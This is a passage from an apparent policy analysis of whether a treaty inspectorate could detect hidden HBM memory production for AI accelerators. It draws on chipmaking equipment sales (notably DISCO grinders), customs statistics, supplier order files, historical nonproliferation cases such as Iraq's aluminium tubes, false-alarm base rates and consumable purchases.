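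More recent figures are larger but less detailed. DISCO's shipments reached a record ¥135.9 billion in April to June 2026, according to Quartr's *Disco (6146) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, TechNews' *AI 加持 晶圓切割機廠 DISCO 出貨額衝歷史新高* (2026), attributes that quarter's growth to generative AI. Sales for April to September rose 32% from a year earlier to ¥257.1 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Disco Corporation Bottom Line Climbs In H1* (2026). Quartr gives sales of ¥114.3 billion for April to June, which leaves about ¥143 billion for July to September, well above DISCO's July forecast of ¥128.5 billion. The company's nine-month forecast, reported in dpa-AFX's *Disco Corporation Expects 9-Month Results To Climb* (2026), implies sales of about ¥132 billion for October to December.

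### What an outsider can infer from the totals

Grinders for integrated circuits came to about ¥23 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from about ¥18 billion a year earlier. If DISCO is right that generative AI was the main cause, AI chips accounted for most of the increase.

That figure can't be read as spending on HBM, because other parts of an AI accelerator also need grinding. DISCO's technical briefing shows that the DRAM dies, logic dies and silicon interposer are each thinned, and that the assembled package is ground again after moulding. The integrated-circuit category presumably also includes flash memory and ordinary processors. The published figures don't separate these products.

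DISCO's sales by region are a poor guide to where HBM is made. Korea is home to two of the three established HBM makers, yet its share of DISCO's sales fell from 14% in April to June 2024 to 6% in October to December 2025. Korean sales fell from about ¥11.6 billion to ¥6.6 billion while both companies were raising HBM output. They may have bought grinders early, as the SUSS customer with spare bonders seems to have done, or turned to other suppliers. Taiwan's share rose from 16% to 28% over the same period. Taiwan makes most of the interposers for AI accelerators, and Micron makes DRAM there, so the rise could reflect interposers, logic, memory or all three.

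China accounted for 34% of DISCO's sales in the last quarter of 2025, the largest share of any country. DISCO says this includes sales to foreign companies' factories in China. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, so even if memory makers caused all of a change in sales to China, they might not be Chinese.

DISCO's figures don't give a reliable estimate of grinder sales to Chinese chip factories. Multiplying China's 34% share of sales by the 68% of grinders that go to integrated circuits and by the ¥34 billion grinder total gives about ¥8 billion, but this assumes that Chinese customers buy the same mix as everyone else, which could be badly wrong. The regional split also includes consumables and services. And DISCO counts applications when it ships a machine but regions when the customer accepts it, so the two splits can describe quite different sets of machines.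 In April to June 2025, the company shipped ¥111.1 billion of goods but recorded only ¥89.9 billion of sales.

Rounding in DISCO's published figures could hide the grinders bought for a small production line. DISCO reports whole percentages, so "30%" for grinders could mean 29.5% to 30.5%, a range of about ¥1.1 billion. If a 300 mm grinder costs ¥200 million (an assumed price), that range would cover five machines, and an undeclared line of 7,000 wafers per month might need fewer. Ordinary changes in demand are larger than this range. Grinder shipments for integrated circuits rose by about ¥5 billion between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, enough for 25 machines at the same price.

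Company totals show general trends, and an inspectorate could check a supplier's private reports against them. They don't include addresses, and even a perfect breakdown by product would locate the tools only by country.

### What import statistics add

Customs data can cover every foreign supplier, including those that publish nothing. But nearly all countries classify goods under a shared system of six-digit codes, and only a few of these codes are for chip-making equipment. Code 8486.20 covers machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits, so a via etcher and a lithography scanner costing a hundred times as much fall under the same code.

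Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit international customs codes. China's eight-digit tariff has a line for plasma dry etchers, but it doesn't separate via etchers from the other dry etchers a chip factory buys. Its line for grinders is meant for machines that make blank wafers, so an importer might declare a grinder that thins finished wafers either there or under "other" chipmaking machines. Temporary bonders and debonders probably go under "other" as well. To count them, an analyst would need the individual declarations, where the description, price and weight might identify the model.

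National import and sales totals are very large compared with the purchases a verifier would be looking for. Bloomberg reported from Chinese customs data that China's imports of chip-making machines rose 14% in 2023 to almost $40 billion. A $1.5 million grinder would be about 0.004% of that. The industry association SEMI, using figures from equipment makers, put that year's equipment sales at about $37 billion in China and $20 billion in Korea. SEMI's Chinese total should be larger than the import figure because it includes sales by Chinese toolmakers. It is roughly $3 billion smaller, probably because the two counts differ in scope and timing, and that difference would buy about 2,000 grinders.

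Import statistics are much more informative when one company dominates a country's exports of a type of equipment. Bloomberg found that China's imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands rose almost 1,000% in December 2023 from a year earlier, to $1.1 billion, just before new Dutch export restrictions took effect. Nearly all of that must have come from ASML, so the trade figure showed what kind of machine was arriving and why. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden surges like this.

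A rise in Austrian shipments to China could come from any of three companies. EV Group, which makes temporary bonders, is based in Austria, but Lam Research makes wafer-cleaning machines there, and Besi, a Dutch company whose machines place dies, also has a plant there. Japanese shipments are even harder to interpret, because Japan exports almost every type of chip-making machine.

Korean trade statistics use ten-digit codes and can be broken down by the trader's city or district. Stock analysts use them to follow the exports of individual Korean equipment makers. An inspectorate could apply the same method to imports and ask why a district without a declared memory plant was buying chip-making machines. The method would be less useful in a district that already has a large DRAM factory, where a hidden HBM line would be easiest to set up. The recorded district may also be that of a head office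 far from where the machine ends up.

Comparing the exporting and importing countries' figures gives a further check. If Japan reports more exports of grinders to a country than that country reports as imports, some machines may have gone elsewhere. But the figures can also differ when no machines were diverted, because exporters and importers value goods differently, record them in different months and treat re-exports differently. Neither set of figures covers machines that a country makes for itself, such as the 300 mm grinder-polishers that the Chinese company Hwatsing sells to Chinese buyers.

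### What is in a supplier's order file

DISCO knows more about its customers' processes than a seller of ordinary machinery would. According to its annual securities report (2026), customers can send in a sample of what they want to cut or grind, and DISCO's engineers try out machines, wheels and settings on it for free. Customers get the results of these "test cuts", so they know which machine and settings to use before they order. DISCO says it has built up a very large body of data from more than 60 years of these tests.

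An inspector would learn far more from a test cut on a 300 mm wafer with buried vias, bonded to a carrier, than from the purchase of a grinder. Even if the customer sent blank wafers to protect its design, the test file would still include the target thickness and the carrier. A customer that wanted to hide its purpose could skip the test and work out its own settings, though that would probably take longer and waste wafers.

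A tool's model number narrows down its likely uses. DISCO's technical briefing lists separate models for 150, 200 and 300 mm wafers. It also lists the DTG8460, which leaves the thick supporting rim common on power-device wafers, so an order for that model would be slight evidence against HBM production. The DFG8560 and its relatives are less informative, because makers of flash memory, power devices and HBM could all use them.

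The options on a grinder order are better evidence of how the grinder will be used than the model is. A factory that grinds wafers on carriers may need a different chuck from one that grinds taped wafers, especially if its carriers are slightly wider than the wafers. It also has good reason to order an infrared gauge. But a flash memory maker might want the gauge too, to reach 30 µm accurately, and an interposer maker would also want the carrier chuck. An order with both options therefore suggests that the factory grinds thin wafers on carriers, but not which product it makes.

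Acceptance tests give more direct evidence of how a machine will be used. The customer normally has the machine grind a set of agreed wafers, then checks their thickness and flatness before accepting that the maker has met the contract. DISCO records a sale only at this stage, so it must have evidence that each machine passed and when. If the test recipe specifies 300 mm wafers on carriers, a final thickness of 35 µm and a stopping point above the bottoms of the vias, the product is HBM or one of the few others with buried vias in thin silicon. A buyer could agree to a simpler test and load its real recipe later, but it would then have no assurance that the machine could do the work it was bought for.

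The file also gives a delivery address, which the public records do not. The maker's engineers usually install and repair the machine there, so the service log can show whether it has moved. An inspectorate could compare these addresses with a list of declared sites. A carrier-ready 300 mm grinder at an undeclared address would justify a question even if its specifications suited several products.

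A treaty body could have trouble getting these files from toolmakers. DISCO said at its 2025 briefing that it generally does not answer questions about a particular customer's orders, machine specifications or throughput, because the answers could reveal production secrets. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and it suggests that DISCO thinks these details reveal how a factory works. A treaty could reduce the intrusion by having the toolmaker search its own files and report only machines that meet agreed criteria and are at undeclared addresses. The inspectorate would then need some way to audit the search.

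The second obstacle is jurisdiction. DISCO sells in China through a local subsidiary, which had sales of ¥126 billion in the year to March 2026, or 29% of the group's total. The Chinese government could forbid the subsidiary to hand over its files. The Japanese parent probably has copies of the main files, since it builds the machines, but it may not have every service report. The Korean subsidiary's dealings with the parent cover maintenance and service, so the Korean sales contracts are probably in Tokyo.

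### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Governments have made serious mistakes with this kind of evidence. In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength 7075-T6 aluminium alloy, and officials in Jordan stopped a shipment that summer. The tubes were 81 mm wide and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Nuclear export rules covered aluminium tubes this strong if they were wider than 75 mm, because such tubes can serve as rotors in a gas centrifuge. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas fast enough to tear a weaker tube apart.

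The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Its analysts pointed to the strong alloy, the tight tolerances, the price, the quantity and the secrecy of the purchase. The inside of each tube was also almost exactly as wide as the rotor in a 1950s centrifuge design by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. Analysts at the US Army's centre for foreign ground weapons agreed, arguing that a rocket would not need such tight tolerances.

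Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes' walls were more than three times as thick as those of Zippe's centrifuge, and the tubes were about half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested before the 1991 Gulf War. They also had a protective coating that Iraq would have had to remove before using them as rotors. A simpler explanation was that the tubes were for rockets, because Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and size since the 1980s to make an 81 mm artillery rocket copied from an Italian one.

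The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of the American intelligence agencies, adopted the majority view that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that experts disagreed about the tubes, but still presented them as evidence of a nuclear programme. The IAEA, which had inspectors in Iraq at the time, reported in March 2003 that it had found nothing connecting the tubes with centrifuges.

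The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, also judged in its 2004 report that rocket production best explained the order. It found no sign that Iraq had restarted its enrichment programme. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specification partly because their rockets were inaccurate. Reviews of the intelligence failure noted that an American 70 mm rocket used the same alloy with similarly tight tolerances, which undermined the claim that rockets didn't need such precision.

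The CIA was right that the tubes could, with enough work, have become centrifuge rotors, and even the dissenters mostly accepted that, but the CIA gave this too much weight. The order was almost exactly what a country making 81 mm rockets would place, and an odd choice for a country designing a centrifuge. Its likelihood ratio in favour of centrifuges was therefore probably below 1, so the order should have slightly lowered suspicion of a centrifuge programme, compared with knowing only that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for one purpose or the other.

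Secrecy is weak evidence of what a buyer plans to make. The CIA took Iraq's efforts to hide its orders for aluminum tubes as a sign that the tubes were for centrifuges. But United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes freely for any purpose, so it had to hide the orders whether it was building rockets or centrifuges. Chinese chipmakers under American restrictions are in a similar position. A firm that buys a deep etcher through a shell company may want it for HBM, but it may also be making logic chips or sensors and have no other way to get the machine.

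Tight specifications require the same caution, because engineers often ask for more precision than they need, for reasons that are hard to guess from outside. If a buyer orders a temporary bonder that leaves an unusually even layer of adhesive, an inspector should check what makers of power chips and interposers have been ordering before concluding that the tool is for memory. The same few suppliers have those orders on file, so an inspectorate could build a record of normal purchases while looking for suspicious ones.

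### The parts bound for Libya

Two years after the tube order, intercepted goods did expose a nuclear programme. In October 2003, American and British intelligence followed a shipment from Dubai to Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. The German and Italian governments had the ship diverted to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. A Malaysian company had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December, Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed what it had been building.

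The seizure wasn't the only reason for Libya's decision. The Libyan government had approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, months before the ship sailed, and historians disagree about how much the seizure mattered. But the seizure was firm evidence that Libya was still buying enrichment equipment during those talks.

This evidence was better partly because the containers held finished parts, machined to the drawings of a particular centrifuge. The aluminium alone would have been as ambiguous as Iraq's tubes. Even so, only people who knew the whole design could recognise the parts, and the Malaysian manufacturer said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

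The other reason is that the agencies already knew whom to watch. They had gathered information on Khan's suppliers for years, partly through informants, and chose this ship because of what they had learned. Customs records alone would have shown machine parts travelling from Dubai, like many other shipments. Even with that help, the search reportedly missed another container of parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in 2004. The case fits Baker's finding that intelligence tips were the main or only trigger for most of the IAEA's discoveries of undeclared sites.

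For HBM, the nearest equivalent to a finished centrifuge part is probably a probe card, rather than an etcher, grinder or bonder. A probe card is the plate of fine contacts that a factory presses onto a wafer to test its dies. Suppliers make each card to fit the contact layout of one chip design, and the layout of an HBM stack follows a published standard. If a site whose operator claims it makes sensors ordered cards with that layout, the order would be much harder to explain innocently than one for a 300 mm grinder. However, the supplier would have to be willing to report the order, and a state with its own probe-card maker could avoid ordering from a supplier that might report it.

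## How much legitimate demand could hide a memory line

Most orders for deep etchers, grinders and temporary bonders come from firms that make something other than HBM. The more machines these firms buy, and the fewer a hidden memory line needs, the more easily the line could go unnoticed. Outside memory and packaging, the main users are makers of image sensors, MEMS and power chips.

### Image sensors

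The market research firm Knometa Research put the world's capacity for image sensors at 1 million wafers per month at the end of 2021 and forecast 1.8 million by the end of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Strong growth in wafer capacity for image sensors expected*. These figures are in 200 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer, the size HBM uses, has 2.25 times the area, so the forecast equals about 800,000 of these wafers per month. The forecast dates from 2022, and the real figure could be well above or below it. Most image-sensor production now uses 300 mm wafers, according to a PwC report summarised by the Russian electronics news site MForum.ru (2026).

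Sony took about half of CMOS image sensor revenue in 2025, according to findings from the research firm Yole Group reported in Elektroniknet's *CMOS Image Sensor Industry*. PetaPixel's *Sony Is Utterly Dominating the Global Image Sensor Market* (2026) cites figures from the newspaper Nikkei that give Sony 53.6%, the Chinese company OmniVision 13.4% and Samsung 13.2%. Yole ranks Samsung second, so Samsung and OmniVision are probably close.

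*China rises to No. 2 in global CMOS image sensors* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese firms together had 21% of the market and had overtaken Korea. If their share of wafers matched their share of the market, they would use about 170,000 300 mm wafers a month. This is only a rough guide, because Chinese firms are strong in cheaper sensors, which would raise their share of wafers, but some of their wafers come from outside China. OmniVision, for instance, has relied on foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) in both Taiwan and China.

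An HBM line could use much of an image-sensor factory's equipment. Lam sells its deep etchers for both sensors and vias, so a 300 mm machine would mainly need a new recipe if it etches fast and evenly enough. The line could also use the grinders, perhaps with a different chuck. The permanent bonders would be little use for today's HBM, and a typical sensor factory has no debonders.

Samsung and SK Hynix both turned old DRAM factories into image sensor factories because the two products need similar tools. SK Hynix is now moving resources from sensors back to memory, according to AnySilicon's *CIS industry*, which carries Yole's release. A former DRAM factory that makes sensors could therefore plausibly hide a memory line, though its older machines might not be able to make the newest DRAM.

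### Motion sensors and other MEMS

MEMS makers shipped 33 billion devices worth $17.1 billion in 2025, according to Yole Group's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2026* (2026). The leaders were Bosch, STMicroelectronics, TDK and Broadcom. Yole also says geopolitical tensions are speeding up MEMS development in China.

MEMS devices are tiny, so they need far fewer wafers than image sensors. Assuming a 200 mm wafer yields 20,000 working devices, or about 1.6 mm² of silicon each, making 33 billion devices a year takes about 140,000 wafers a month. This is equal in area to about 60,000 wafers of 300 mm.

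Few of those wafers are 300 mm. MarketPublishers' *Global 8-inch MEMS Sensor Chip Market*, a market research listing, describes 200 mm as the industry's mainstream size. The source is weak, but its claim fits the age of most MEMS lines. The subtitle of Yole Intelligence's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2024* (2024) includes "300mm confirmed", so some production is moving to the larger size. A MEMS maker has a good reason to own deep etchers, but most of them can't hold a 300 mm wafer, so for now it is poor cover for an HBM line.

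### Power chips

Infineon is the largest maker of power semiconductors, and onsemi and STMicroelectronics usually come next in industry rankings. According to the PwC report, most power transistors and diodes are still made on 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, but a growing share is made on 300 mm wafers, especially low-voltage transistors and chips for cars.

China's 200 mm capacity is large. MForum.ru, citing the Chinese site ijiwei, gives 355,000 wafers a month for SMIC and 190,000 for Hua Hong, the country's two biggest foundries. These figures are second-hand, and both foundries make many products besides power chips. But the machines on these 200 mm lines could not process a 300 mm HBM wafer unless their owners converted them.

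Demand from AI is pushing power-chip makers to expand. TrendForce expects the ten largest foundries to use nearly 90% of their 200 mm capacity in 2026, up from about 80% in 2025 (Evertiq, *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity*, 2026). AI servers are a main cause. *AI power chip boom revives 8-inch fabs* (Jo, 2026) reports that two Korean foundries are adding 200 mm capacity for the same reason. Chinese makers have raised prices as demand from AI servers and electric vehicles grows (DIGITIMES, *China power semiconductor makers raise prices as AI and vehicle demand grows*, 2026). An inspector therefore can't assume that a rise in tool purchases during an AI boom comes from memory production.

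Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of new 300 mm wafer capacity for older kinds of chip, according to TrendForce. One example is WingSkySemi, a Shanghai factory with a stated capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. It is probably the source of the 300 mm power chips that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary has begun to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*.

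| Ordinary user | Approximate volume | Wafer size | Largest makers | Tools an HBM line could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensors | 800,000 wafers a month in 300 mm equivalents (2022 forecast for end of 2026) | Mostly 300 mm | Sony, Samsung, OmniVision | Deep etchers, grinders |
| MEMS | 60,000 wafers a month in 300 mm equivalents (estimate from device numbers) | Mostly 200 mm | Bosch, STMicroelectronics, TDK, Broadcom | Few, because of wafer size |
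| Power chips | No comparable total | Mostly 150 and 200 mm, with 300 mm growing | Infineon, onsemi, STMicroelectronics | On 300 mm lines, grinders and sometimes deep etchers, bonders and debonders |

Image sensors therefore provide the most cover for etchers and grinders, while power chips are the only one of the three products in the table that could often explain a 300 mm debonder. None of the three normally needs all the tools of an HBM line, but interposer makers do, so they provide better cover.

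### How few machines a hidden line would need

This example uses assumed machine speeds and prices. Suppose a state wants to process 10,000 HBM wafers a month in secret. A wafer holds about 430 core dies of HBM4's size. If 60% of them end up in working stacks of 12, the line makes about 215,000 stacks a month, enough for roughly 27,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

A 55 µm via takes about 8 minutes to etch at 7 µm a minute, the speed threshold in the American control. Loading and pumping bring the chamber time to 10 minutes per wafer. A chamber that runs 70% of the time can therefore process about 3,000 wafers in a 30-day month, and the line needs four chambers. If the etch took twice as long, each wafer would need 18 minutes and the line would need six chambers. Production etchers often have several chambers around one robot, so four chambers could be in a single machine.

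Grinder throughput is harder to estimate because it depends on how thin and smooth the wafer must be. Removing 700 µm at 4 µm per second takes about three minutes, and fine grinding and polishing take a few more. A machine with separate stations can work on several wafers at once, so 12 wafers an hour is a reasonable guess. At 70% uptime, each grinder can process about 6,000 wafers a month, and the line needs two.

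A temporary bonder has to coat, bake and press each pair of wafers. At an assumed 10 wafers an hour and the same uptime, one bonder handles about 5,000 wafers a month, so the line needs two. Laser debonders reportedly process 20 to 30 wafers an hour, so one could just keep up, though a cautious operator would buy a second.

The line would therefore need about ten pieces of equipment for these steps. At $3 million for each etch chamber, bonder and debonder, and $1.5 million for each grinder, they would cost about $27 million. The line would also need plating, deposition, polishing and stacking tools, and the DRAM wafers.

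Chip-equipment makers sold $135.1 billion of machines worldwide in 2025, including $49.3 billion to China, according to SEMI (2026). At that rate, China's buyers spend $27 million, the price of the ten pieces of equipment, in about five hours. GalaxyCore, a Chinese maker of image sensors, plans to raise up to 4.2 billion yuan ($627 million) for 300 mm capacity and new sensors (Li, 2026, *Chinese image sensor maker GalaxyCore raises the stakes in high-end CIS*). About 4% of that would pay for the ten pieces.

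Purchases of blank wafers would be even weaker evidence of a hidden line. World silicon shipments in 2025 were 12,973 million square inches, according to SEMI (2026), or the equivalent of about 9.9 million 300 mm wafers a month. One Chinese supplier sells more than 1 million a month, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). The hidden line would use 1% of that supplier's output, and a DRAM maker that converted part of its existing production might need no extra wafers.

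These comparisons understate how much the line would stand out to someone with better records, because the totals include lithography scanners and hundreds of other machines. Deep etchers are a much smaller market. If every image-sensor wafer spent five minutes in a deep etcher, 800,000 wafers a month would need about 130 chambers, and a year's growth at Knometa's forecast rate would need about 15 more. Four extra chambers would then equal about a quarter of the world's yearly growth in that use. The five minutes is a guess, but the calculation suggests that an order too small to show up in national statistics could be quite noticeable in the sales records of the few companies that make deep etchers.

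The same is true of grinders. At the assumed price of ¥200 million, the ¥34 billion of grinders that DISCO shipped in the last quarter of 2025 would be 170 machines, so two machines would be about 1% of the quarter's shipments.

A much smaller line would still matter to a treaty. At 1,000 wafers a month, a state could make enough memory for about 2,700 accelerators a month, or more than 30,000 a year. One etch chamber, one grinder, one bonder and one debonder would be enough for that output.

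### How many innocent sites an alarm would catch

SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* (2026) covers more than 400 facilities and production lines at 200 companies, from research laboratories to large factories. Suppose that adding power-chip, packaging, memory and research sites brings the number of legitimate owners of such tools to 600, and that two more sites make undeclared HBM. The base rate of undeclared HBM production among owners would then be about 0.3%.

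Suppose an inspectorate flags any site that has received both a 300 mm deep etcher and a 300 mm debonder within two years. Assume this rule catches 80% of undeclared HBM sites and also flags 5% of legitimate sites, mostly interposer makers and research centres. It would miss some undeclared sites because they would use machines they already owned or buy from a maker that doesn't report its sales.

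On average, the rule flags 1.6 guilty sites and 30 innocent ones, or about 19 innocent sites for each guilty one. A flagged site has about a 5% chance of making undeclared HBM. The number of innocent sites flagged depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Legitimate sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Innocent sites per guilty site flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
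| 20% | 120 | 75 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 5% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 73% |

The table assumes that two sites are guilty. If only one were, the number of innocent sites flagged for each guilty one would double. If none were, every flagged site would be innocent, and the inspectorate could not tell this from the number of flags.

Raising the hit rate would help much less than lowering the false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, even a rule that caught every site with a hidden memory line would flag 15 legitimate sites for each one it caught. The hit rate may also fall once the rule is known, because a state could order the etcher and the debonder three years apart, or have a sensor company buy the etcher and pass it on.

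An inspectorate could manage 30 innocent sites if it only wanted to ask questions. For comparison, the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. A 5% chance of guilt is enough to justify a letter asking what a debonder is for, but it is a poor reason to demand entry. Thirty innocent sites would be far too many for accusations or sanctions, and probably for surprise inspections of commercial factories with secrets to protect.

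### The case that purchases are useless as evidence

A sceptic could argue from these numbers that purchases should play no part in verification. A hidden line needs about ten machines. Legitimate users buy far more than that every month, and their demand is growing. SEMI expects spending on equipment for MEMS and sensor factories to rise 26% to $13 billion in 2026 and another 44% in 2027. Much of the growth in 300 mm production of older chips is in China, which would probably receive the most scrutiny under an AI treaty. A state that already owns many of these machines could convert some to HBM without buying anything.

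The argument is convincing against using purchases as proof, but weaker against using them to choose which sites to inspect, because its totals mix all kinds of machine and buyer. An inspectorate with suppliers' records would see individual orders and could compare each one with the buyer's stated products, its past orders, or a declaration. Each comparison would rule out some innocent sites, but a careful cheat could evade it.

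### Orders that don't fit the declared product

The American rule of December 2024 already covers such mismatches. It lists eight warning signs, called red flags, that an exporter must resolve before going ahead with a sale. One arises when a factory that doesn't make advanced chips orders equipment designed for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this indicates that the factory makes, or intends to make, advanced chips. The via etcher belongs to a group of controlled tools that the Bureau gives as an example, so an order for one from an older sensor factory would presumably raise the flag.

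Other red flags concern the buyer and its requests. A distributor with no factory might order a machine that the maker normally customises and installs for the final user. A new customer might ask for a tool that the maker designed for a company now under restrictions, or might employ that company's senior managers or process engineers. A customer might also ask for service on a machine altered for more advanced work.

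One red flag applies when a factory that makes ordinary chips is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips in a way that lets production run across both. The Bureau then treats them as a single facility unless the exporter can show otherwise. This would be useful for HBM, because a state could etch the vias in its DRAM factory and thin the wafers next door, in what it describes as a power-chip plant.

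WingSkySemi illustrates how the comparison with declared products would work. The 300 mm products that Nexperia's subsidiary named are bipolar devices, rectifiers and parts that protect circuits from static electricity. Makers usually thin wafers for such chips, and at the speeds assumed above, 30,000 wafers a month would take five grinders. An order for five or six grinders would therefore fit the declared products, but an order for a reveal etcher wouldn't, because none of those products has buried copper vias.

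The comparison works best when a factory makes a narrow range of products, and many factories don't. Foundries make whatever their customers order, so a foundry could truthfully declare a long list of products, some of which need deep vias. A foundry's products also change. TrendForce reports that Taiwanese foundries are moving 300 mm capacity from display chips and image sensors to power chips, so their new tool orders may not match what they made a year earlier.

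A cheating state could also choose a cover story that fits the tools it wants to buy. A declared interposer plant, for example, would have a legitimate use for via etchers, reveal etchers, grinders, bonders and debonders. An inspector would then need to check that the plant ships as many interposers as its machines could make. The mismatch test therefore catches careless buyers and those whose cover story predates their HBM plans, such as a sensor company later recruited to buy an etcher.

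Exporters may also judge a mismatch poorly because they want the sale. Chinese toolmakers selling to Chinese factories have no reason to apply American red flags.

### A sudden rise in buying

An inspectorate could also compare a firm's orders with the firm's past orders. If orders arrive at random, a small company that averages two deep-etch chambers a year would order six or more in about one year in 60, so four extra chambers for a hidden line would stand out. A large company that averages 25 a year would order 29 or more in about one year in four, so the same four chambers would look like ordinary variation.

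Real orders vary more than this, because factories buy in batches when they expand. DISCO's shipments of grinders for integrated circuits more than doubled between the first and second calendar quarters of 2025, from about ¥12 billion to ¥26 billion, then fell 30% and rose 28% in the next two quarters. Its grinder shipments for other semiconductors, mainly power chips, rose 80% in the last quarter of 2025. These totals cover many customers, so individual companies' orders probably vary even more.

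Some sudden rises in orders look suspicious but have an innocent cause. In October 2025, the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, and the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Nexperia's factories in China. The Chinese subsidiary built up local suppliers and, after 330 days, announced a complete Chinese supply chain for power transistors and logic chips on 300 mm wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). An inspector who saw only the orders would see a Chinese factory rapidly adding 300 mm capacity during a technology dispute, which is also what a hidden programme might look like. The cause was in the trade press, so an inspectorate should check there before it writes to anyone.

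A state could easily evade this test by buying one etch chamber a year for four years, which would be within the normal range for nearly any company. It could also spread the orders across several subsidiaries, but it would eventually have to bring the machines together at one or two sites, and service engineers might notice.

### Declared uses that an inspector can check

Declarations would raise the base rate of guilty sites among those left unchecked. Suppose 95% of the 600 legitimate sites declare their tools and products, and inspectors confirm the declarations. If the two guilty sites stay outside the system, 30 legitimate sites and two guilty ones remain unchecked. The rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag an average of 1.5 innocent sites and 1.6 guilty ones. A flagged site would have about an even chance of being guilty, up from 5%, although the signature is no stronger.

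The American rule contains a small version of such a system, License Exception RFF, which lets exporters sell older equipment to certain restricted factories that don't make advanced chips. The exporter must notify the Bureau 45 days before shipping, with the buyer's name and address, the items and the price. The exporter must also report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. If it learns that the use has changed, it has one business day to tell the Bureau. Only one restricted company was eligible at the start, and the Bureau expected 306 advance notices a year.

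All of that information comes from the exporter, so the system depends on what the exporter can see. A toolmaker with engineers on site would probably notice new 300 mm glass carriers, but might not notice that wafers with buried vias were going through a grinder at night. A treaty would need inspectors who could enter the factory.

The rule also requires exporters who send HBM stacks to some packaging companies under a separate exception to check that the number of stacks in the finished chips matches the number they sent. If the difference is more than 1%, they must resolve it before shipping more, or report it to the Bureau within 60 days. A treaty could require a similar check of machine time against wafers shipped. For example, if a sensor factory declares 14 deep-etch chambers and its wafers each need 10 minutes, it can make about 42,000 wafers a month, which an inspector could compare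 with its actual shipments.

Machine time is much harder to account for than finished stacks because factories often run below capacity. Samsung's 200 mm lines were only about 70% loaded, according to unnamed sources in MForum.ru's report. At that load, a factory with 14 chambers has about four idle, enough for the hidden 10,000-wafer line. At 90% load, a factory would need 40 chambers to have four idle. Inspectors should therefore look more closely at large factories with low declared output, though a weak market produces the same pattern.

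The even-odds calculation also fails if the guilty sites are inside declared ones. A state could declare a real DRAM or interposer factory, let inspectors confirm its products, and run the HBM line in a part of the plant or on shifts that they don't see. Declaring the factory would then put the guilty site in the group that inspectors trust most. To find the HBM line, inspectors would need records of what the machines have processed since delivery.

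## What consumables show about a line in use

A delivery record doesn't show whether anyone ever switched the machine on. One of SUSS's customers owned more temporary bonders than it could use, and a hidden line might run on grinders bought ten years ago. Consumables, the materials a line uses up as it runs, provide some of the missing evidence. A factory uses up grinding wheels and adhesive only when it thins wafers, so regular reorders suggest that it is processing them.

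### What each step uses up

The table lists the consumables in the order the process uses them. The suppliers are examples, and the shelf lives are rough industry norms that vary by product.

| Consumable | Some suppliers | Specific to vias or thin wafers? | Keeps for | Use depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etch gases | Resonac, Kanto Denka | Hardly | Years | Minutes of etching |
| Copper-plating chemicals | BASF, MacDermid Alpha, Shanghai Sinyang | Only the via-filling additives | Years for copper salts, about a year for additives | Mostly wafer area |
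| Polishing slurry | Fujimi, Entegris, Anji | Hardly | 6 to 12 months | Minutes of polishing |
| Temporary adhesives and release layers | Brewer Science, 3M, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | To thin wafers | 6 to 12 months | Wafers bonded |
| Carriers | Corning, AGC and Schott for glass, wafer makers for silicon | Glass ones, to thin wafers and fan-out packages | Indefinitely | Wafers bonded, divided by reuses |
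| Grinding wheels | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu, Asahi Diamond | Hardly | Years | Silicon removed |
| Dicing blades | DISCO, Kulicke & Soffa | No | Years | Length of cut |
| Tapes | Lintec, Nitto, Mitsui Chemicals | Hardly | 6 to 12 months | Wafers ground or cut |

Purchases of sulphur hexafluoride, the etching gas, are weak evidence of a via-etch line, because electrical companies buy most of the world's supply to insulate high-voltage switches. At an assumed flow of one litre a minute, an eight-minute via etch uses about 50 grams per wafer. A line processing 10,000 wafers a month would use about half a tonne a month, which a power company might buy for one large substation. Octafluorocyclobutane, the film-forming gas, is also weak evidence, because chip factories of all kinds use it to etch insulating layers.

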